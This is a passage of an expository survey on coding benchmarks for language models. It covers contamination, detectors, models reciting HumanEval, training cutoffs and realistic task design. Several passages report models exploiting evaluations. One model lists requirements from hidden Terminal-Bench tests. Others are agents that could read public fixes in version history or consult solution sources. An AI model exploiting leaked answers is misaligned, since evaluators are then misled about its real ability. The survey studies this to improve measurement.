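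| Dolos | Structure of the code | Scores 0 for a near-copy that someone had turned into comments, and 100 for a program that counts numbers up to zero when the solution counts those from zero up |
| Embeddings | Meaning of the descriptions | Can confuse a similar topic with the same task |

Matton and colleagues compared three benchmarks with two training sets of problems and answers written by language models. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Most HumanEval prompts had a very close match in one of the training sets, evol-instruct, while the LBPP prompts were less similar to both sets.

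They then added evol-instruct to the training of one of Cohere's Command R models. Its score rose by 9 points on HumanEval and 2 on MBPP, and didn't change on LBPP. The language models that wrote evol-instruct may have reproduced HumanEval problems. Alternatively, a set of 110,000 prompts may cover most of the short puzzles that anyone would think of. LBPP is also harder, so training on more easy puzzles might not have helped there even if no problems had leaked.

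Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, tested methods for detecting overlap on 540 hand-labelled pairs of benchmark and training problems. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are real overlaps with the share of real overlaps that the method flags, and is 1 for a perfect method. Word matching scored 0.57, a cut-off on embedding similarity 0.58, and a version of Riddell and colleagues' method 0.65. Their own system, which uses embeddings to make a shortlist and GPT-5 to judge it, scored 0.92.

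The simple methods did worse than these numbers suggest. About 49% of the pairs counted as overlaps, so a script that flagged every pair would score 0.66. But nearly half of the pairs counted as overlaps share only a way of solving the problem, and a method designed to find copies should ignore them. This may be why an older detector, which also uses GPT-5 as the judge, found only 17% of the overlaps but raised no false alarms.

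Di and colleagues also discard pairs that involve only basic operations, such as adding up a list, because these tasks are common in tutorials. This removed 18.6% of the pairs their system had flagged. The same rule would remove many of the problems in an introductory programming benchmark. Some overlap with the training data is unavoidable in such a benchmark, since a model learns to write loops by training on many of them. For these exercises, it is more useful to test whether the model still succeeds when the details change.

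### When the training data are secret

Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a problem. One signal is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text a high probability. Memorised code has low perplexity, but so does common code. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector based on perplexity alone was right only 40 to 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

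Their replacement detector first trains a stand-in model on half of a benchmark's problems. It learns how the stand-in's answers to those problems differ from its answers to the rest, for example in passing more tests or staying closer to the reference solution, then looks for the same differences in the suspected model's answers. Zhao and colleagues tried it on 108 APPS problems that other researchers had found in StarCoder-7B's training data. That model's pass@1 was 4.9 times higher on these problems than on the others. The detector identified a little over 65% of them.

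Recitation is much stronger evidence. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave base models (models that have not yet had training to follow instructions) a few solved examples and a problem, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some went on to write out the next problems in the benchmark. Qin and colleagues counted a problem as leaked only if the model produced its full prompt and the full reference solution, apart from differences in capitals and spacing:

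| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | HumanEval score | Score with recited problems marked wrong | MBPP problems recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 9.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% | 0% |
| Hy3 preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because they feared that models had already seen public problems. Five years later, one model could reproduce nearly all of it from memory. ERNIE and MiMo even reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from one of the prompts.

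The low figures for MBPP are partly due to the set-up. The models could write only 256 tokens per MBPP problem, compared with 1,024 for HumanEval, and had one attempt instead of four. On MBPP+, with 1,024 tokens, ERNIE reproduced 44.7% of the problem descriptions, but it rarely also matched the reference code.

Marking every recited problem wrong is harsh, because a model that can recite the add-1 exercise could probably solve it anyway. Leaving those problems out gives very different scores. MiMo solved about 98% of the 43 problems it didn't recite, almost the same as its full score, while DeepSeek solved about 75% of those it didn't recite and Hy3 about 89%. These scores aren't a fair estimate either, because a model may have memorised problems that it didn't recite, so only new problems can show how well MiMo or ERNIE writes short functions.

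Leakage also affects benchmarks with larger tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) covers two collections of real bug fixes from GitHub and reports that closed models score significantly lower when fixes they have probably seen are removed.

### Which leaks raise scores

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested whether it matters which part of a problem leaks. They compared four cases:

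- only the input leaks, such as a description of a function
- only the output leaks, such as the code
- both leak, but in separate places
- both leak together, as a pair

They couldn't retrain the study's two large models, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder, so they built test sets from the models' published training data. To test output-only leakage, for example, they took 100 functions from the data and wrote new descriptions for them. They also made a control version of each test set by changing names in the code and the corresponding words in the descriptions, while keeping the logic and length the same. A higher score on the original than on the control is a sign of memorisation.

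Only leaked pairs raised the large models' scores. On code generation, the originals scored 5.62% to 21.82% higher than the controls. In the other three cases, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

Not all of this applies to coding benchmarks. For the large models, Yang and colleagues tested code generation only with leaked outputs and leaked pairs. The results for the other two cases come from translating code between languages or summarising it. They measured how closely each answer's text and structure resembled the reference code, and didn't run tests. The largest gain, 21.82%, is a rise from 4.72 to 5.75 on a 100-point scale, which a model could achieve without solving any more problems.

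The output-only result seems to conflict with Riddell and colleagues' finding that StarCoderBase did far better on MBPP problems whose solutions it had seen. The two are compatible if those solutions usually appeared next to a description, as they would in a copy of MBPP or a folder of commented exercises. The search was only for code, so it doesn't show whether they did.

Yang and colleagues also trained two much smaller models from scratch and planted test problems in the training data. One of them, GPT-2, gained from leaked pairs when they tested it straight away. The gain disappeared after further training on the task with up to 100,000 examples, but remained after a few passes through only 500 examples. That result may not carry over to today's chatbots, whose later training is far more varied and can itself include benchmark problems.

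### Whether leakage changes the rankings

Leakage would matter less if it raised every model's score by the same amount. When Riddell and colleagues removed the leaked problems, their three models stayed in the same order. Matton and colleagues found that the order of 28 models differed between HumanEval and LBPP.

Riddell and colleagues' test was unlikely to show a change in the models' ranking. StarCoderBase led on MBPP by more than 20 points, and the other two models had trained on the same collection, so leakage couldn't favour one of them over the other. Removing every problem with a match above 80 did shrink StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia, from 23.8 points to 13.9. Riddell and colleagues say that a general conclusion would need more models.

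Matton and colleagues switched to a different benchmark, so their new ranking also reflects LBPP's harder problems and the model used to filter them. Some of the changes in rank may be due to chance, since many neighbouring models in the HumanEval ranking are only a point or two apart, and the standard error on LBPP's 161 problems is close to 4 points.

Leakage can change rankings when some models have seen much more of a benchmark than others. The four models that Qin and colleagues tested had very unequal exposure. ERNIE had the highest average over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2, but the lowest, at 68.6, when recited problems earned no credit. Although the zero-credit rule exaggerates this reversal, we can learn very little about which of two models writes better code from their HumanEval scores if one can recite 96% of the problems and the other 7%.

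### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Dated contest problems allow another check. If a model's score drops sharply on problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data end, it had probably seen some of the earlier problems.

Jain and colleagues found that some models scored lower on newer LeetCode problems in LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's scores dropped on problems published after its official cutoff in November 2023. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models had no comparable drop, so the later problems were probably not much harder. The DeepSeek and GPT-4o scores stayed fairly level on problems from AtCoder, possibly because solutions to LeetCode problems are more common on the web.

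The evidence on Codestral, a code model from Mistral, is weaker. Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. If the 511 problems were spread evenly over the 13 months, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about zero to 17 points.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a fall in scores over time isn't enough to prove leakage. They asked five leading models to forecast events that happened after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five did significantly better on the older questions, although they couldn't have seen any of the answers. A model knows more about the circumstances of events soon after its cutoff, so it forecasts them better. Contest problems depend much less on current events, but later ones may be harder, especially if setters are now writing them to defeat models.

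Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a jump exactly at a known cutoff, or comparing the model with a control whose exposure doesn't change at that date. When they applied such methods to leading models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five models had done better on the older questions, but they found no significant leakage in these models at the cutoffs they tested.

*Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a code-search benchmark, rewords LiveCodeBench problems to remove the effect of memorisation and compares two models on the original and reworded versions. Rewording lowered Gemini 3 Flash's scores on both older and newer problems. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by a lot on the older problems but not at all on the newer ones, which start in January 2025. The paper suggests that the newer problems probably came after Claude's training cutoff. But Anthropic gives July 2025 as the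 end of that model's training data, so Claude may have trained on at least the earliest of them. Perhaps fewer copies of the newer problems were on the web by then.

### Defences and what they cost

Collecting only new problems works only if there are enough of them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports cutoffs as late as June 2026 for Anthropic's current models. LiveCodeBench collected about 39 problems a month in its first year. At that rate, a model with a June cutoff would have about 200 unseen problems by early December, and a score of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of ±7 points.

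Training cutoffs are often uncertain. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot don't publish theirs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has two, September 2025 for its main training data and May 2026 for its later training data, so a tester who used only the first would treat eight months of possibly leaked problems as unseen. For models without a published cutoff, using the release date, as LiveCodeBench does, is safer than assuming that training data end three months before release, as *BenchChecker* does.

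Selecting problems by publication date to avoid ones that models have already seen hardly works for introductory programming, because courses reuse exercises and practice sites' dates are unreliable. AtCoder's beginner contests are probably the nearest thing to a steady supply of new, easy problems.

New hand-written problems can cover any topic, and models haven't seen them when they are first written. That changes after publication, so a team that wants unseen problems every year has to pay its experts to write new ones every year.

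Rewording existing problems takes less work than writing new ones, and PythonSaga did it by hand. Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 software tasks and on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have memorised the original tasks, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. Testing both versions on a model that has never seen the originals would help separate the two explanations, but such models are hard to find for a popular benchmark.

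Keeping only the answers private, as MHPP does, has fewer drawbacks than hiding the whole benchmark. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that leaked descriptions alone do little harm, though they didn't test this for large models writing code. But anyone can still solve the public problems and post the solutions, and problems leaked together with their solutions do raise scores. Hiding everything prevents this, but then outsiders can't check the problems for faults, and the maker of a commercial model still receives the prompts during testing.

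Tests must also stay off the public web, even if the model can't see them during a run. Terminal-Bench hides its tests from coding agents while they work, but the benchmark's files are online. Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions it had received for 66 of the tasks. For 34 of them, it listed requirements that appear only in the hidden tests. One task asked for a piece of music in four parts without giving vocal ranges, and the model listed all four ranges that the tests check. The previous version, Kimi K3, did this on 6 tasks.

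Some makers publish their benchmark but try to keep it out of training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists encryption and canary strings among the options. A canary string is a unique piece of text in the benchmark's files that lets AI companies find those files and remove them from training data. It is easy to add, but it works only if the companies filter for it. It also fails when someone pastes a single problem into their own project without the string.

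## How realistic the tasks are, and for whom

A benchmark can have sound tests and problems that no model has seen, and still measure a skill its readers don't need. People usually call a benchmark realistic if its problems resemble work that somebody does, so the label depends on who that somebody is. Learners, job candidates, contestants and working developers all write code to someone else's request, but their tasks and judges differ:

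| Person | Typical task | What counts as success | Nearest benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | An exercise on this week's topic | Passing the tests, often with marks for style | Course half of CSEPrompts |
| Job candidate | A compact puzzle on a standard technique | Working code and a clear explanation | Interview tier of APPS |
| Contestant | A new puzzle with exact limits | Passing every hidden test in time | CodeContests, LiveCodeBench Pro |
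| Working developer | A loosely described change to a large program | Colleagues accept the change | Bug fixes from real projects |

Course exercises are realistic tasks for students, even when no company would need the resulting program. Beginners in Python have to write programs like the greeting exercise in CSEPrompts, so Raihan and colleagues' claim that the benchmark reflects classrooms is reasonable. These problems are a better place to start than a set of bug fixes for a teacher who wants to know whether a chatbot can do the homework.

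### One task in four styles

One exercise for beginners is to write a function that calculates a grocery bill from a tax rate and a list of items, each with a name, a quantity and a price. The table shows how such a task might look in four styles. The wordings are illustrations, not quotations.

| Style | The grocery task | What the solver has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | Return the total price with sales tax, rounded to two decimal places. (One worked example follows.) | Very little |
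| MBPP sentence | Write a function to find the total grocery bill with tax. (Three tests follow.) | The layout of the list and the rounding, both from the tests |
| Contest story | Ana has 200,000 kinds of goods in her trolley. The shop changes one price at a time, 200,000 times. Print her bill after each change. | A fast enough method |
| Course handout | Part B, 10 points. Write the function with a loop, reuse your answer to Part A, and match the sample receipt. | Which rules carry marks, and the exact layout |

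In the contest version, adding up the whole bill after every change would take 40 billion steps. The solver has to realise, without any hint in the story, that adjusting the previous total is enough.

Austin and colleagues conjecture that the models of 2021 did so badly on contest problems because contest setters use a style that "obfuscates the underlying algorithms", while MBPP's literal descriptions put more weight on writing code. Testing this would require giving models the same contest problems in plain words. The wording can't be a permanent obstacle, though, since o4-mini-high later solved most of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench Pro from the contest statements.

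The counterargument is that working out what someone wants is part of a programmer's job. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, makes this case against most existing benchmarks in its own benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its example is a Terminal-Bench task that asks an agent to write a faster version of part of a Python library. The prompt lists the features to leave out, explains how the hidden tests work and requires a speed-up of at least 5,000 times. Users seldom write such complete instructions. They expect an agent to reuse the project's existing code, follow its conventions and write tests that catch bugs without being told.

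Real users leave things out of their requests, which is a good argument against very detailed prompts but a weak one for contest stories, because contest setters leave out different things. A contest setter hides the method but states the requirements exactly, including the maximum input size. A shop manager who reports that "the bills are wrong in the new branch" hasn't stated the requirements at all. The developer has to discover that the branch charges a different tax rate, after which the code may be trivial. MBPP's plain sentences suit a researcher who wants to test only the writing of code. Someone choosing an assistant to handle vague requests needs problems that contain them, which contest sites don't supply.

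### Problems as beginners describe them

Most benchmarks have only one wording per problem, usually written by an experienced programmer. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HumanEval in which n cars drive one way along a road and n drive the other way, passing through each other undamaged. The task is to count the collisions, and the answer is n squared. A model that fails may only have misread the story, as with the problems that Tambon and colleagues reworded.

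StudentEval includes many descriptions of each problem. It has 48 problems, most of them from the quizzes, labs and homework of first programming courses. Between November 2022 and May 2023, 80 students at three US institutions wrote 1,749 prompts for these problems. All the students had completed exactly one Python course.

The students saw each function's name and inputs, along with three or four tests, but no written description, because an expert's phrasing might have influenced theirs. Each student described the function in English, and a server sent the description to Codex without the tests. The server ran the resulting code and showed the student which tests the code failed. Students could edit their description and try again, or move on. They got through eight problems, after three for practice, in about 75 minutes.

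In one problem, a function turns numbers into letters and starts a new string at every −1, so [0, −1, 1, −1, 2] becomes ['A', 'B', 'C']. The expert description in the 2023 version of the paper (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues) is to build one string with a space for each −1, then split it at the spaces. One student's longer description of the same method worked 80% of the time. Another student asked the model to "create a new string and add it to the list" at each −1, which never worked. Most people could guess the meaning from the examples, but a program that follows these words exactly ends up one string short, because the example has three strings and only two −1s.

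Students succeeded at the first attempt on about 29% of the problems they tried, and on about 58% in the end, judging by the sizes of the groups into which the team sorted the prompts. The team then ran 12 models on those groups. The table gives the pass@1 of four:

| Model | Prompts that worked at once for the student | Prompts that worked after retries | First prompts that failed | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
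| Code Llama Python, 34 billion parameters | 73.5% | 64.7% | 12.7% | 53.3% |
| StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion | 65.3% | 51.7% | 8.7% | 30.4% |
| Phi-1, 1.3 billion | 59.2% | 36.4% | 12.6% | 51.2% |
| StarCoderBase, 1 billion | 24.9% | 13.0% | 2.0% | 15.2% |

Codex solved all 48 problems from the experts' descriptions, but only because the team required this of every problem. The low scores on failed prompts are also partly due to filtering, as with LBPP, because Codex had already failed on those prompts. The HumanEval column doesn't show how much novice wording lowers scores either, since its problems are different and often harder. Novice wording clearly causes failures on problems that the models can solve, but the table exaggerates the effect.

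Babe and colleagues also conclude that StudentEval separates models better than HumanEval does. A larger StarCoderBase model scored four times as high as the smallest one on student prompts that had worked after retries, but only twice as high on HumanEval. Phi-1 scored within about two points of the largest Code Llama on HumanEval but 28 points below it on those student prompts. Phi-1 was trained on textbook-style material, so it may have had trouble with descriptions that don't sound like a textbook. This is good evidence that HumanEval overstated Phi-1's ability, but weaker evidence for the general claim, because the 1,749 prompts cover only 48 problems.

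A student's success can also be luck. One prompt that had worked on the first attempt described how to capitalise every other letter of each word, starting with the first letter in odd-length words and the second in even-length words. StarCoderBase generated at least seven programs from it that behaved differently from one another.

### What the students left out

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether students' vocabulary was to blame when their prompts failed. In StudentEval's prompts, they replaced technical terms with words students use, such as "integer" with "whole number", and also did the reverse. They then ran two Llama 3.1 models on the edited prompts. Some loose terms did harm, such as calling a list a "set", which is a different type in Python. But putting the standard term into a prompt did not reliably improve it.

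Missing information mattered much more. Lucchetti and colleagues listed the facts a model needs for each problem, typically three to six. Final prompts that included all of them succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% for those missing at least one. The comparison is a little circular, because the team compiled the lists partly from prompts that had worked. In the grocery exercise, one student explained the multiplication, addition and tax but forgot the rounding. The expected answer to the first test is 15.44, and the unrounded bill is 15.4401. The student added a sentence about decimal places and passed.

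Many students reworded the prompt without adding anything. Those who returned to the same wrong result eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for everyone else. A companion study, *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), found that students kept adding detail to an old prompt when they would have done better to start again.

Part of this difficulty arose because the set-up showed the 15.44 to the students but not to Codex. A beginner today can paste the tests into a chatbot, which can then work out the rounding from them. Users can also answer questions or correct a first attempt, which most benchmarks don't allow. Austin and colleagues tried this in 2021 on a set of MBPP problems, with a person giving the model short hints in English. The share solved rose from 30% to 65% over four turns. A one-shot score therefore understates what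 a patient user can get out of a model, though part of the improvement comes from the user's hints.

### Categories from real use, text from models

*DevBench*, which researchers at Microsoft and Caltech first published in January 2026, uses an approach between writing problems and collecting them. Its categories come from records of whether developers accepted, edited or rejected more than a billion suggestions from code-completion tools, which offer to continue the code a developer is typing.

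The team drew 50,000 of these, favouring suggestions that developers had rejected or heavily edited. Three researchers labeled 3,000 by situation and by what went wrong, and the team merged the labels into six categories:

- using a library's functions correctly
- inferring the purpose of the surrounding code
- translating between code and English
- continuing with very little context
- extending a pattern in the existing code
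- completing complicated syntax

Privacy rules kept the team from publishing users' code, so models wrote the problems and people reviewed them. About a third of the rejections were for overly simple or textbook-perfect code. The remaining 1,800 problems are spread evenly over six programming languages and average 58 lines of code, compared with 11.5 for HumanEval by the same count. In one problem, the model has to write a method that resumes a paused subscription. The method must check that a waiting period has passed and reuse an existing function so that the change appears in a log.

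DevBench's categories are realistic, but its text is synthetic. Its problems are also harder than ordinary use, because the team looked for situations where suggestions fail. Python and JavaScript account for about 55% of real completions but only a third of the problems. A score of 40% doesn't mean that developers would reject 60% of a model's suggestions. The categories also describe only people who type code with a tool's help, and agents can now take on whole tasks.

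The current version tests nine models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 43.5% of the problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 40.5%. The smallest model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 18.0%. Translation between code and English was hardest, with no model above 31.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest on extending patterns, at 60.4%, but solved 32.4% of the syntax problems, compared with 51.4% for GPT-5.5.

The C# results look wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 9.9% of the C# problems, which DevBench treats as a real weakness at C#. Mistral Medium 3.5's C# answers had a text similarity of 0.00 to the reference code, although almost any two pieces of C# share some words or letters. Yet a model acting as judge gave Mistral's answers an average of 9.22 out of 10 across all six languages. Even if its answers in the other five languages all scored 10, its C# answers must have averaged at least 5.3, which is unlikely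 for blank or unrelated text. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than a total failure at C#. Without C#, Opus 4.7 would average about 46.6%, so the order of the top three is doubtful.

### Whether short problems predict larger work

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Code2Bench*, ran ten models on HumanEval and on functions from recent GitHub projects. They took code committed between May and September 2025, after all the models' training cutoffs, and kept functions that work without the rest of their project. Each function has about 500 tests. All ten models scored far lower on the new functions than on HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 97% on HumanEval and 40.1% on the 217 Python functions that need no libraries.

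Code2Bench attributes the gap to harder code, memorised HumanEval answers and stricter tests. The source of the problems may also contribute. GPT-4o wrote each statement from the developer's own comments, and the developer's function decides which answers are right. As in MBPP, a sensible answer fails if the function does something odd that the statement doesn't mention. On average, 6.9% of the answers passed at least 98% of their tests but not all. The paper calls these an "illusion of correctness", but some may have failed only because of such undocumented behaviour.

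The ranking also changes with the kind of work. Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, scored almost 10 points below Claude Sonnet 4 on functions without libraries, but both scored 38.7% on functions that use them. Each score has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the tie could be partly chance. In DevBench, rankings of model and language combinations differed considerably between the six categories, with an average correlation of 0.44 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between using libraries and inferring purpose was only 0.16. If scores on one kind of short problem don't predict scores on another well, they are unlikely to predict performance on whole projects precisely.

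Short problems are better for ruling out weak models than for showing that a strong model can do a developer's work. In the Code2Bench comparison, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters came last on all three problem sets, and a model that can't write a 20-line function is unlikely to repair a large program. But HumanEval is too saturated to reveal much about strong models. Even the Code2Bench problems are single functions, because the benchmark's filter discards code that depends on the rest of a project, and working with such code is much of what makes a developer's job difficult.

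### Real projects have faults too

One way to make benchmarks more realistic is to collect whole tasks from working software. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each gives the model a project's code and a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request that someone filed. The model changes the code and passes if the project's own tests pass.

Many of these tasks are smaller than they sound. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the accepted fix changes about 17 lines on average. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, call the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents, but say it is limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects and has a high risk of leakage.

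The human-written fixes are public, and a copy of the project can include them in its version history, where an agent could read them. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group deletes all history after the issue and cuts off network access when it runs the benchmark. These steps stop an agent from looking up the answer but can't remove it from the model's training data.

The tests can also reject correct solutions, such as one that renames a function, because developers wrote them to check their own fix. Epoch AI therefore tells models not to change the tests, and leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines. The original makers had 93 developers check the problems, with three reading each one. Epoch AI still estimated that 5 to 10% contain errors, and now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

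Even that estimate may be low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, which found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. That is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also found increasing leakage and stopped using the benchmark, which it had helped create in 2024.

Tests can also be too lenient. METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review model-written fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers covered three of the 12 projects and would have rejected many of the fixes. So even when a task is realistic, passing its unit tests doesn't mean a fix would meet a developer's standard.

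Cognition tries to supply that standard. In FrontierCode 2.0, maintainers write the marking criteria for tasks from their own projects. Some criteria are blocking, and an answer that misses any of them scores zero. Others give credit for work the prompt only implies, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring piece of code. In Cognition's October comparison of eight models, scores ranged from 17.7% for Kimi K3 to 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the previous version, the same eight scored between 43.9% and 54.6%.

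Cognition used real projects but still had to write material of its own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, often because reviewers found special cases that the original developers had missed. An automated check also found a security hole in one project's code. Benchmark makers also have to guard against leakage. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs of the benchmark's previous version score zero if the agent consulted a source that contains the solution.

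The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gives the same figure for the first version, which had 150 tasks, so that set took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The tasks count as collected only because they began as problems somebody once had, since experts have rewritten most of the solutions and all of the marking.
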